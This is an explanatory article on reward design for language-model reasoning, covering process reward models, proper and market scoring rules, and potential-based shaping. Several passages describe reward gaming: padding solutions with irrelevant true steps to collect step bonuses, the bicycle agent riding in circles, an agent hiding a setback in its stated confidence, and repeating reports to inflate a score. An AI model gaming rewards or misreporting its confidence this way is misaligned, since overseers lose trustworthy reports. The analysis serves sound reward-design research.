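# When rewarding each reasoning step for improving an estimate preserves outcome incentives

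## Outcome rewards, step rewards and scores for estimates

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward measures how well it did, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers use this method to teach language models to solve problems by writing out their reasoning. They can reward the model once, for its final answer, or at every step. Step rewards give the model more to learn from, but they can also train it to collect those rewards at the expense of right answers. One family of step rewards, based on how much each step improves an estimate, avoids this problem under conditions that economists and computer scientists have worked out.

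Take a small problem. Someone rolls two fair dice. What is the chance that the total is at least 10? A language model might answer in four steps:

1. The total has to be 10, 11 or 12.
2. Two dice can fall in 36 equally likely ways.
3. A total of 10 comes up in 3 ways, 11 in 2 ways and 12 in 1 way, which makes 6.
4. The chance is 6/36, or 1/6.

The answer is right, so suppose it receives a reward of 1, to be divided among the steps. Step 1 does little more than restate the question. Step 3 makes most of the progress toward the answer, and a model can easily get it wrong by counting only two ways to make 10 (4 and 6, 5 and 5), when the 4 and the 6 can fall in either order. Equal shares would reward the restatement in step 1 as much as the count in step 3.

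### Policies, states and returns

A *policy* is the rule that chooses the next step given everything written so far, which is called the *state*. Here the policy is the language model, which takes in the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step, as in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats each line of a solution as one step, and adding a line to the text gives the next state. The policy gives every possible next line a probability and then draws one, and this draw is the only source of chance.

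A *reward* is a number that measures how well the model did. An *outcome reward* comes once, at the end, for the final answer, and a *step reward* belongs to one intermediate step. The *return* from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, with later rewards possibly discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the dice solution receives a reward of 1 at step 4 and nothing before. The return from step 1 is then 0.9³, about 0.73, if γ = 0.9, while the return from every step is 1 if γ = 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that developers training language models usually set γ to 1 because they care about the response as a whole.

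Training on a return makes small adjustments to the model's parameters. After the model writes a solution, the training program computes, for each step, the direction of change in the parameters that would have made that step more likely. It then multiplies this direction by a number that measures how well things went. A positive number makes the step more likely in future, and a negative number makes it less likely. The number is usually the return minus a baseline, such as an average return. Subtracting a baseline makes learning steadier and, as Lambert shows, does not alter the expected direction of change as long as the baseline does not depend on the step chosen. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method for reasoning models, takes its baseline from several answers to the same question. If five of eight attempts at the dice problem succeed, the baseline is their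 average, 0.625. Before any rescaling, the multiplier is then +0.375 for every step of a right solution and −0.625 for every step of a wrong one.

So within a single solution, the restatement gets exactly as much credit as the count. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the main weakness of outcome rewards, which are easy to compute wherever a program can check answers but do not show which step caused the success. The difference emerges over many attempts. The restatement appears in both right and wrong solutions, so the updates that make it more and less likely roughly cancel, while the correct count appears mostly in right ones. This takes many samples, and step rewards are an attempt to reduce that number.

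### Correctness, level and difference

A step reward can measure three different things. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer when it starts from the dice problem alone, and that chance changes as follows (the figures are invented).

| Step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2. Finds 36 ways | yes | 0.70 | +0.10 |
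| 3. Counts 6 | yes | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 3, with the slip: counts 5 | no | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| 4. Concludes 1/6 (after counting 6) | yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

*Correctness* is whether the step is true and follows from what came before. The *level*, which reinforcement learning calls the value, is how good the position is after the step. With an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and no discounting, the level is the chance of eventually being right. The *difference*, or advantage, is how much the step raised or lowered that chance.

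The restatement shows that the three can differ widely. It is correct and has a level of 0.60, but it didn't change the estimate. A reward for the level gives this step 0.60, even though the estimate was already 0.60 before it.

Setlur and colleagues give an example of this doing harm in beam search, where a program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising few. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position. A search that ranks by the level of that chance keeps the harmful step and discards the position from which the helpful step started.

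Levels and differences also depend on which model finishes the solution. A strong model might recover from the slip in step 3 most of the time, so the slip would lower its chance of a correct answer only a little. The step's correctness does not depend on the model, since five is the wrong count in any case.

### Reward models and step labels

Developers can't observe these quantities directly in a new solution, so they train separate models to predict them. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right, and training one requires only finished solutions and a way to check their answers. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step, so its training data must include a label for every step.

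Human raters are one source of labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), raters marked each step of model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The training set holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team used labels only up to the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that after a mistake, it is no longer clear what makes a later step correct. For example, if the dice solution has mistakenly counted 5 ways, it is unclear whether "5/36" is a correct next step. When Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick one solution out of 1,860 for each test problem, it picked a right one 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for their ORM. The two models were trained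 on very different data, so step labels may not account for the whole gap, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that held the data fixed.

Labels like these are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the raters with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had another model, the completer, finish it eight times. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 otherwise. If only one of the eight completions corrects the slip in the dice count and reaches the right answer, the soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a flawless step.

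Sampled completions therefore estimate a level, even when the people using them want correctness. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects to this approach because a PRM should judge the current step, and training it on completions makes it predict future success instead. *SCAN* (2025) adds that the completer also makes mistakes, so a sound step can get a poor label because of a later error. *SPRM* (2026) objects that labels from sampled completions do not isolate what each step contributed, and raises the same objection to copying the final verdict onto every step.

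Some newer methods don't use step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that writes out a judgment on each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. Only the verdict is rewarded, on the assumption that good verdicts require good judgments of the steps. Gadetsky and colleagues derive their training signal from the probabilities that an existing language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" markers placed after each step. Both methods are meant to measure correctness. All of these models are called PRMs, so readers can't tell from the name which of the three quantities a given model measures.

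### Scoring an estimate

Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) are usually trained to maximize the same formula, y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r), where y is the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and r is the model's output. Forecasters call this the logarithmic score, one of a class of scores that reward honest estimates.

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the probability reported and what then happened. It is *proper* if a forecaster who wants the highest expected payment can do no better than report their actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give the definition for any number of possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event with reported probability p, the two best-known strictly proper rules are

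- the logarithmic score, y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened;
- the Brier score, here with a minus sign so that higher is better, −(p − y)².

Why does honesty pay under the logarithmic score? Let q be the forecaster's real belief that the event will happen. The expected score for reporting p, and its slope as p changes, are

E(p) = q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

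E′(p) = q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score peaks at p = q. The expected Brier score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), which also peaks at p = q.

Some sensible-looking payments lack this property. Suppose the forecaster receives p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects to receive 0.3 + 0.4p, and does best by claiming certainty. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), the same person's expected score is −0.61 for an honest report of 0.7 and −0.76 for an exaggerated 0.9. Claiming certainty has an expected score of minus infinity, because of the 30% chance of being wrong.

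A proper score can serve as an outcome reward when the model's final answer is a probability. It also gives a second kind of level, the score of the current estimate, and a second kind of difference, the change in that score. If a model moves its forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the event then happens, its logarithmic score rises from −0.693 to −0.357, so the step earns 0.336. Market scoring rules pay each forecaster in a sequence for the improvement on the previous report, and the payments add up to the final score minus the initial one. These scores can be calculated only once the outcome is known. They are different from the chance of finishing a solution correctly, which the reasoner's own steps can change.

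### What it means to preserve outcome incentives

A policy is best if it has the highest expected return, J, from the start of the problem. Adding step rewards to the outcome reward *preserves outcome incentives* if exactly the same policies are best with the step rewards as without them.

Rewarding correct steps can fail this test. Suppose each correct step earns 0.1, a right answer earns 1, and solutions can have at most 20 steps. The four-step dice solution earns 1.4. Nineteen true but irrelevant statements, such as "36 is an even number", followed by a wrong answer earn 1.9. A right answer padded to 20 correct steps earns 3.0, so a policy that answers correctly in four steps is no longer best, although it is as good as any under the outcome reward. The other half of the definition rules out a step reward that exactly cancels the outcome reward. All policies would then tie, so the old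 best ones would still be best, but so would every bad one.

A step reward equal to the discounted change in a fixed score of the state preserves outcome incentives in general. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as an established result in the field.

Preserving incentives does not guarantee fast learning. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, prove that bad scores from a language model cannot change which policy is best when the scores enter the reward as discounted changes. They leave the question of whether the scores speed up training to experiment, since a poor score can still slow learning.

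The definition also covers only optimal policies, and a model in training rarely has one. Two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still produce different models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same 120-billion-parameter model on the same news questions with five strictly proper scores as the final reward. Under all five, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. After training, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.043 with the logarithmic score, 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.095 with a score that puts most of its weight on forecasts near one half, compared with 0.110 before training. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the exact ranking could change.

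Preserving outcome incentives also doesn't make the reasoning sound. Consider another solution to the dice problem: "A total of at least 10 needs a 6 on the first die, and the chance of that is 1/6." The reasoning is wrong but the answer is right, so this solution earns the same outcome reward as the careful count. Uesato and colleagues measured how often this happens on grade-school word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right gave a wrong answer 23.5% of the time, close to the 22.3% of a model trained to imitate full written solutions. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a reasoning error, against 11.4% of the second's. The human raters disagreed considerably about what counted as an error, so those two figures are rough, but the gap persisted when the team used an ORM to select among many solutions (12.4% against 4.4%).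 A step reward that preserves outcome incentives still favors neither the careful count nor the flawed solution, so a developer who wants to favor the careful count has to change the incentives.

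## Market scoring rules: paying each report for its improvement on the last

A proper scoring rule gets an honest forecast from one person. An organizer who pays ten people this way gets ten forecasts and no agreed method of combining them. A betting market produces a single number, the price, but only when enough people want to bet on the same question at the same time. The economist Robin Hanson designed the *market scoring rule* to avoid both problems. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes it as a scoring rule that forecasters use in turn, where anyone can take over by agreeing to pay off the last person who used it.

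### How the payments work

The mechanism runs as follows.

1. An operator, who wants the forecast and is willing to pay for it, publishes an opening estimate p₀.
2. A trader who disagrees replaces it with p₁. Another trader may replace p₁ with p₂, and so on. Everyone can see the current estimate.
3. The event happens or fails to happen.
4. Each trader receives the score of their own estimate minus the score of the estimate they replaced.

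If s(p, y) is the score of estimate p when the outcome is y, the t-th report earns the *improvement payment*

s(pₜ, y) − s(pₜ₋₁, y).

The payment is negative if the new estimate turns out worse than the old one, so Hanson requires traders to deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss. A trader who repeats the current estimate earns zero.

With the logarithmic score, the payment is b ln(pₜ/pₜ₋₁) if the event happens and b ln((1 − pₜ)/(1 − pₜ₋₁)) if it doesn't. The operator chooses b, which scales the payments. Suppose b = 1, the operator opens at 0.5, and three traders then move the estimate to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9.

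| New estimate | Estimate replaced | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.336 | −0.511 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.560 | +0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.811 | −1.792 |
| Total | | +0.588 | −1.609 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. If the event happens, the third trader earns 0.811, which is more than the operator pays out in total. Of this, 0.560 is for undoing the second trader's mistake, and the second trader pays that part.

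Online markets usually present these payments as a purchase of shares. In the version that Chen and Vaughan describe, a share pays 1 if the event happens, and its price rises as people buy. A buyer who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 buys 0.847 shares for a total of 0.511. The buyer makes 0.847 − 0.511 = 0.336 if the event happens and loses 0.511 if it doesn't, as in the first row of the table. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) lists Ford, Google, General Electric, Chevron, and the British and Czech governments among those that have used markets of this kind.

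### Why a single report should be honest

Consider a trader who believes that the event has probability q and can replace the current estimate, p_old, with any p. Under the logarithmic score the trader's expected payment is

[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)] − [q ln p_old + (1 − q) ln(1 − p_old)].

The second bracket does not depend on p, so the trader can only affect the first. The first bracket is the ordinary expected logarithmic score, which is highest when p = q. The same argument works for every proper scoring rule, because subtracting a number that the trader can't affect doesn't change which report is best.

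An honest trader's expected profit follows from setting p = q:

D(q‖p_old) = q ln(q/p_old) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p_old)).

This quantity is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of q from p_old, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so anyone who disagrees with the current estimate expects to profit by changing it to their own. It isn't symmetric, since D(0.7‖0.5) is 0.082 and D(0.5‖0.7) is 0.087. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) calls this link between profit and divergence a well-known property of the logarithmic rule and credits it to Hanson. Under the Brier score, the expected profit is (q − p_old)².

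If the three traders in the example report what they believe, they expect to earn 0.082, 0.192 and 0.551, respectively. The second trader expects a profit despite losing 0.560 if the event happens.

Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, state that this result assumes each trader reports only once, cares only about the expected amount of money, and can afford any loss the best report might bring. The argument also depends on the reports not affecting the event. Hanson points out that it doesn't cover traders who report more than once, since an early report can influence others' actions and so change the profit from a later one.

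The mechanism can still be useful when traders have limited budgets, even though this breaks one of its assumptions. Suppose the first trader believes 0.7 but can lose at most 0.3. Moving the estimate from 0.5 to p risks a loss of ln(0.5/(1 − p)), so this trader has to stop at about 0.63, but the estimate has still moved in the right direction. With three or more possible outcomes, Fortnow and Sami prove that no smooth market scoring rule always leads a trader with a limited budget to move the estimate straight toward their belief. Traders with different beliefs can even make the same report, so the next trader cannot work out what they knew.

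Even with good incentives, a trader may be unable to form a good estimate. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had language models trade under the logarithmic rule. Each market had three traders with different private clues, which together settled a yes-or-no question. Each trader had to infer the others' clues from price movements. Galanis chose questions for which theory predicts that rational traders will reach the right answer. In 1,772 markets run with eight models, the median final probability on the right answer was close to 1 in the two easier kinds of puzzle, 0.73 in a harder kind and 0.5 in the hardest. Newer models did better on the three easier kinds. On the hardest, they were confidently wrong less often but mostly stayed near 0.5. The payment rule was the same in every case, and the difficulty was working out what the other traders must have known.

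### Telescoping and the operator's loss

Because each trader's payment subtracts the previous trader's score, most of the terms disappear when the payments are added:

[s(p₁) − s(p₀)] + [s(p₂) − s(p₁)] + … + [s(p_T) − s(p_T₋₁)] = s(p_T) − s(p₀).

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This cancellation is called *telescoping*. In the example, it gives

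ln(0.7/0.5) + ln(0.4/0.7) + ln(0.9/0.4) = ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588.

The operator would have paid the same amount if one trader had moved the estimate directly from 0.5 to 0.9. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) states the general result that the operator's cost depends only on the opening and final reports, no matter how many people take part or how often they change the estimate.

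The operator's loss is limited because the final estimate can give the true outcome a probability of at most 1, and ln 1 = 0. Under the logarithmic rule, the operator therefore never pays more than −b ln p, where p is the probability that the opening estimate gave to the true outcome. Opening at 0.5 with b = 1 limits the loss to ln 2, or about 0.693. With N possible outcomes and equal opening probabilities, the limit is b ln N, as Chen and Vaughan note. For example, with ten outcomes and b = $100, the operator can lose at most about $230.

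The limit is higher if the opening estimate is badly wrong. An operator who opens at 0.9 might have to pay up to 2.303 if the event does not happen. Even so, Hanson recommends opening at one's own belief because this minimizes the expected cost. An operator who believes 0.9 and opens there expects to pay at most 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, compared with 0.693 for opening at 0.5. This maximum of 0.325 is the *entropy* of the opening estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is. The expected cost reaches it when the traders end up certain of the right answer.

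Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) calculate in *LOPMM* that, if the final estimate is right, the operator's average loss is b times the divergence of that estimate from the opening one. In the example this is D(0.9‖0.5) = 0.368, because the operator loses 0.588 with probability 0.9 and gains 1.609 with probability 0.1. The expected payment thus measures how much the final estimate differs from the opening one, and an intermediate estimate of 0.4 adds nothing to it.

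The cancellation works only within a single sequence of estimates. Moshrefi and colleagues study parlays, which are bets that several events will all turn out a certain way. One market covering every joint outcome of M yes-or-no events has a maximum loss of bM ln 2, but calculating its prices becomes impractical as M grows. Separate markets for each combination of events are easy to run, but there are 2ᴹ − 1 of them, and the operator pays for the same information in every market it affects. When the team replayed recorded trades on 83 professional basketball games, separate markets lost $174,050, while a design that passed information from smaller combinations to larger ones earned $31.

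### One agent making every report

A language model that updates its estimate after each step of reasoning resembles a market in which one trader makes every report. The model receives the reward for every change in score, so its total reward is s(p_T) − s(p₀). If someone else sets the opening estimate, the model can influence this total only through the final score, s(p_T).

These payments therefore preserve outcome incentives, whether they are added to a final-score reward or replace it. The agent's total differs from the final score by an amount fixed before the agent starts, so the same policies are best either way. An agent that maximizes its expected total still does strictly better by making its last estimate honest.

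Honest intermediate estimates are optimal for the agent, but so are absurd ones. Suppose the agent reports 0.01, then 0.99, then 0.9, starting from the same 0.5. If the event happens, the payments are −3.912, +4.595 and −0.095, which add up to 0.588, as before. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the final answer, but it does matter to a developer who wants to use the running estimate, for example to decide when the agent should stop and ask a person for help.

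Paying the full score of every estimate, the level, gives the agent a reason to be honest throughout. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, consider an agent that works through a task and states after each step how likely it is to succeed in the end. Their Trajectory Proper Score is a weighted sum of the scores of all these forecasts:

w₁ s(p₁, y) + w₂ s(p₂, y) + … + w_T s(p_T, y),

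where every weight is positive and the evaluator fixes the weights in advance. Let qₜ be the true probability of success given everything that has happened up to step t. If s is strictly proper, reporting qₜ at every step gives a higher expected total than any other way of forecasting. To prove this, Raghu and colleagues look at one step at a time. Given the history so far, any report other than qₜ has a lower expected score at that step. The shortfalls can't offset one another, because none of them is negative and all the weights are positive. The total shortfall is zero only if every forecast is honest. They also prove that scoring only the last forecast leaves the earlier ones undetermined, and the same holds for improvement payments, whose total depends on the same final score.

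The difference shows up when an agent would prefer to hide a setback. Suppose its honest estimates are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, but at the second step it repeats 0.7 instead of reporting the drop. Under improvement payments, its total is unchanged. Under equally weighted levels, the false report lowers its expected total by D(0.4‖0.7) = 0.192, the same amount that the second trader in the market expected to earn by correcting 0.7 to 0.4.

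Raghu and colleagues used their score to evaluate the confidence that Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, stated in 201 simulated customer-service tasks. Most of the stated probabilities were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Rescaling them to match the actual success rates raised the logarithmic version of the score by 5.67. A common measure of how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures changed by only 0.01, so it had barely reflected the model's overconfidence. The original forecasts scored far worse than a constant forecast equal to the average success rate, and the rescaled ones scored only 0.008 better.

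### Paying for levels changes how long the agent continues

Raghu and colleagues prove their theorem for a fixed number of steps. An agent that decides for itself when to stop faces an additional incentive, which becomes visible when the levels are written in terms of improvements. Let dₜ be the improvement payment at step t. With equal weights of 1,

s(p₁) + s(p₂) + … + s(p_T) = T s(p₀) + T d₁ + (T − 1) d₂ + … + d_T.

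Each improvement counts once for every step at which the agent still benefits from it, so intermediate estimates matter under this scheme. But the first term, T s(p₀), also depends on the number of steps, so it is constant only if the agent can't choose T.

The logarithmic score is never positive, so adding another report's score can never raise an agent's total. Suppose an agent has just reported 0.5 and could take one more step, after which it would believe either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. If it stops, its expected total is −0.693. The extra report has an expected score of −0.325, so continuing lowers the expected total to −1.018. The agent does best to stop, even though another step would raise the expected score of its final estimate from −0.693 to −0.325.

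Adding a constant to the score reverses the problem. A score of 1 + ln p for an event that happens, and 1 + ln(1 − p) for one that doesn't, is still strictly proper. But an agent that believes the probability is 0.9 expects to receive 0.675 each time it reports that estimate, so it gains by repeating the same honest report until it reaches the step limit, even though the repetitions add no information.

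Averaging the levels instead of adding them doesn't solve this either. Suppose the agent reports 0.5 and then 0.9, both honestly. Its expected average is −0.509. Repeating the 0.9 eight more times raises the average to −0.362, because the uncertain first report now counts for a tenth of the average instead of half. Raghu and colleagues adjust their weights to the length of each run, but they present their score as a way to evaluate forecasts, and their theorem doesn't cover an agent that chooses the length to improve its score.

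Improvement payments avoid this problem. A constant added to the score cancels when one score is subtracted from the next, and a repeated estimate earns nothing. If the agent that reported 0.5 started from an opening estimate of 0.5, it has earned zero so far and expects to earn 0.368 from the additional step, which equals the expected increase in its final score.

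## Potential-based shaping: when step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

The cancellation behind improvement payments also appears in reinforcement learning, where it is called *potential-based shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that step rewards with this structure never change which policies are best. Researchers were already using extra rewards to speed up learning, and some of these had taught agents the wrong behavior.

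### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. They reported in 1998 that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned a reward on the part of each lap that led toward the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

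Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal just past the last one. Each move along the row earns -1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move earns 2 and a backward move still earns -1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal.

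We can fix this by giving the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in value to each move's reward. A forward move still gets the extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3. The total reward for a round trip is therefore −2, the same as without the bonus.

### The theorem and its proof

Let x₀ be the problem, xₜ the text after step t, and T the number of steps. A *potential* Φ assigns a number to every state. Potential-based shaping adds the following *shaping reward* to whatever step t already earns:

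Fₜ = γΦ(xₜ) − Φ(xₜ₋₁).

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with potential-based shaping rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

To see why it holds, add up the shaping rewards over a whole solution. The return from the start multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, so the total is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(x_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(x_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

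The sum telescopes, as in a market scoring rule, because each intermediate potential appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of γ. The policy can't affect Φ(x₀), which depends only on the problem. If the task never ends, γᵀΦ(x_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the designer has to set the final potential to zero. In both cases, shaping lowers every solution's return by Φ(x₀), and so lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount.

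This preserves the ranking of all policies. As *Reward Shaping* points out, a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping rewards is equally close to optimal without them. The argument also works from any later state x. Shaping lowers the expected return of each possible next step by the same amount, Φ(x), so it doesn't affect which step is best.

The invented chances of success for the dice problem can serve as a potential, with γ = 1 and a potential of 0 once the solution ends. The rewards in the table include the outcome reward at step 4, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

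| Step | Potential after it, right solution | Reward | Potential after it, solution with the slip | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2. Finds 36 ways | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 3. Counts 6 (or 5) | 0.95 | +0.25 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| 4. Concludes | 0 | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 | 0 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| Total | | 0.40 | | −0.60 |

Without shaping the totals would be 1 and 0. Both have fallen by 0.60, the potential of the problem itself.

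### Whether any other step reward is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that isn't potential-based may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthened this result in *Calculus on MDPs*. They showed that a designer who knows only that certain transitions are impossible must still use a potential-based added reward to preserve the best policies for every original reward and every environment that fits this knowledge. Their proof assumes that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to them.

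The converse is about guarantees across many environments, so a bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular one. Suppose a model can either work a problem out or guess, guesses are always wrong, and each guess earns a bonus of 0.3. If working it out always succeeds and earns 1, the bonus doesn't change the best choice. If working it out succeeds only 20% of the time, it earns 0.2 on average, and guessing becomes the better choice.

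For a known task, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give a direct test in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* At every point, each action that maximizes the total of present and future step rewards must also maximize the expected outcome. A single step's score isn't enough to decide this, because a low-scoring step may make higher-scoring steps possible later. The test is slightly looser than requiring the same set of best policies, since the step rewards may favor some outcome-optimal actions over others. Applying it requires knowing the best outcome achievable after each action, which is usually what training is supposed to discover. Potential-based shaping passes the test without requiring that knowledge.

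Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling of Search and Learning* that when a language model solves a mathematics problem, the current text and the next step determine the next state. Because the text contains every earlier step, only one sequence of steps leads to it. Any step reward that depends on the text is therefore a change in some potential. Without discounting, that potential is the sum of the step rewards so far.

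With a bonus of 0.1 for each correct step, the model could raise its reward by writing irrelevant truths about the number 36. This bonus is the change in a potential equal to 0.1 times the number of correct steps written so far. The model keeps the accumulated bonus at the end. If the last step subtracted that total, the bonus would leave the best policy unchanged. For a model that writes out its reasoning, whether such a bonus changes the best policy therefore depends on the potential's value at the end.

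### The conditions one at a time

The potential depends on the state and can also depend on facts the policy can't influence, such as an answer key. Each intermediate state appears in two shaping rewards, at the end of one step and the start of the next, and its potential has to be the same in both.

In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the theorem still holds when the potential changes during training, so that Φ(x, t) depends on time as well as on the state. The shaping reward uses the potential of each state at the time the agent reached it, and the sum telescopes as before. They showed that the agent can converge even if the potential does not, contrary to what some researchers had thought, and they tested agents with random potentials that never converged.

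A developer who keeps retraining a process reward model (PRM) while using it as the potential can make the shaping terms cancel by scoring each state once and using that score in both neighboring steps. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms no longer cancel if a training program reuses stored solutions and updates the potential after a step but keeps the old one before it. Recomputing both with the current model restores the cancellation, although the policy then trains on a series of slightly different rewards. Bahrpeyma also warns that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters. A developer can avoid that dependence within a round of training by computing the potential from a frozen copy of the model.

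**The discount factor matches.** The γ in the shaping reward must be the one that the learner uses in its returns. Suppose the learner discounts but the designer pays plain differences, Φ(xₜ) − Φ(xₜ₋₁), with a final potential of zero. The discounted total is then

−Φ(x₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(x₁) + γΦ(x₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(x_T₋₁)].

The bracket depends on the route the solution takes, so the best policy may change. With the matching formula and γ = 0.9, a restatement that leaves the potential at 0.60 earns 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.06, whereas it would earn zero without discounting. Plain differences are correct when γ = 1, the usual choice for language models.

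Shaping can change the best policy when the potential at the end of an episode is not zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One earns no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, so it prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

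Setting the final potential to zero solves this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated. Grześ had proposed in earlier work to cancel the shaping reward on the last step instead, but the total would then depend on the potential of the state just before the end, which the policy can also influence. The zero-potential rule covers any state where a run stops, including one where it reaches a time limit. A language model that runs out of space in the middle of a solution therefore loses its accumulated potential too. The same text can keep its usual potential in a run that continues past it.

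Without discounting, a final potential that is the same for every ending works as well as zero. Klassen's goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is only one goal. With discounting, a constant final potential c adds γᵀc to the return. This amount depends on the length of the solution, so only zero is safe if the length can vary.

**Training uses the full return.** The proof compares the sums of rewards over whole solutions, so it doesn't cover *myopic credit*, where training credits each step only with its own immediate reward.

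### Improvement payments as shaping rewards

A market scoring rule with a single trader matches undiscounted shaping almost term by term.

| Market scoring rule | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|
| opening estimate, p₀ | the problem, x₀ |
| estimate after report t, pₜ | the text after step t, xₜ, which contains pₜ |
| score, s(pₜ, y) | potential, Φ(xₜ) |
| improvement payment, s(pₜ, y) − s(pₜ₋₁, y) | shaping reward, Φ(xₜ) − Φ(xₜ₋₁) |
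| total payment, s(p_T, y) − s(p₀, y) | total shaping reward, Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀) |

The score depends on the outcome y, which the reasoner doesn't know. This isn't a problem if the reasoner can't influence y, because the terms cancel whether y is 0 or 1, so they also cancel on average.

Markets and shaping differ at the end, where a market pays for the final score but shaping requires a final potential of zero. There are two ways to reconcile them.

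If the purpose is a good final estimate, the outcome reward can be the final score, s(p_T, y). If the potentials are the scores of the earlier estimates and the potential at the end is zero, the last step's total reward is the outcome reward minus the previous potential, s(p_T, y) − s(p_T₋₁, y). This is exactly the reward for improvement at that step. Rewarding each step for improvement is therefore equivalent to rewarding the final score and adding potential-based shaping.

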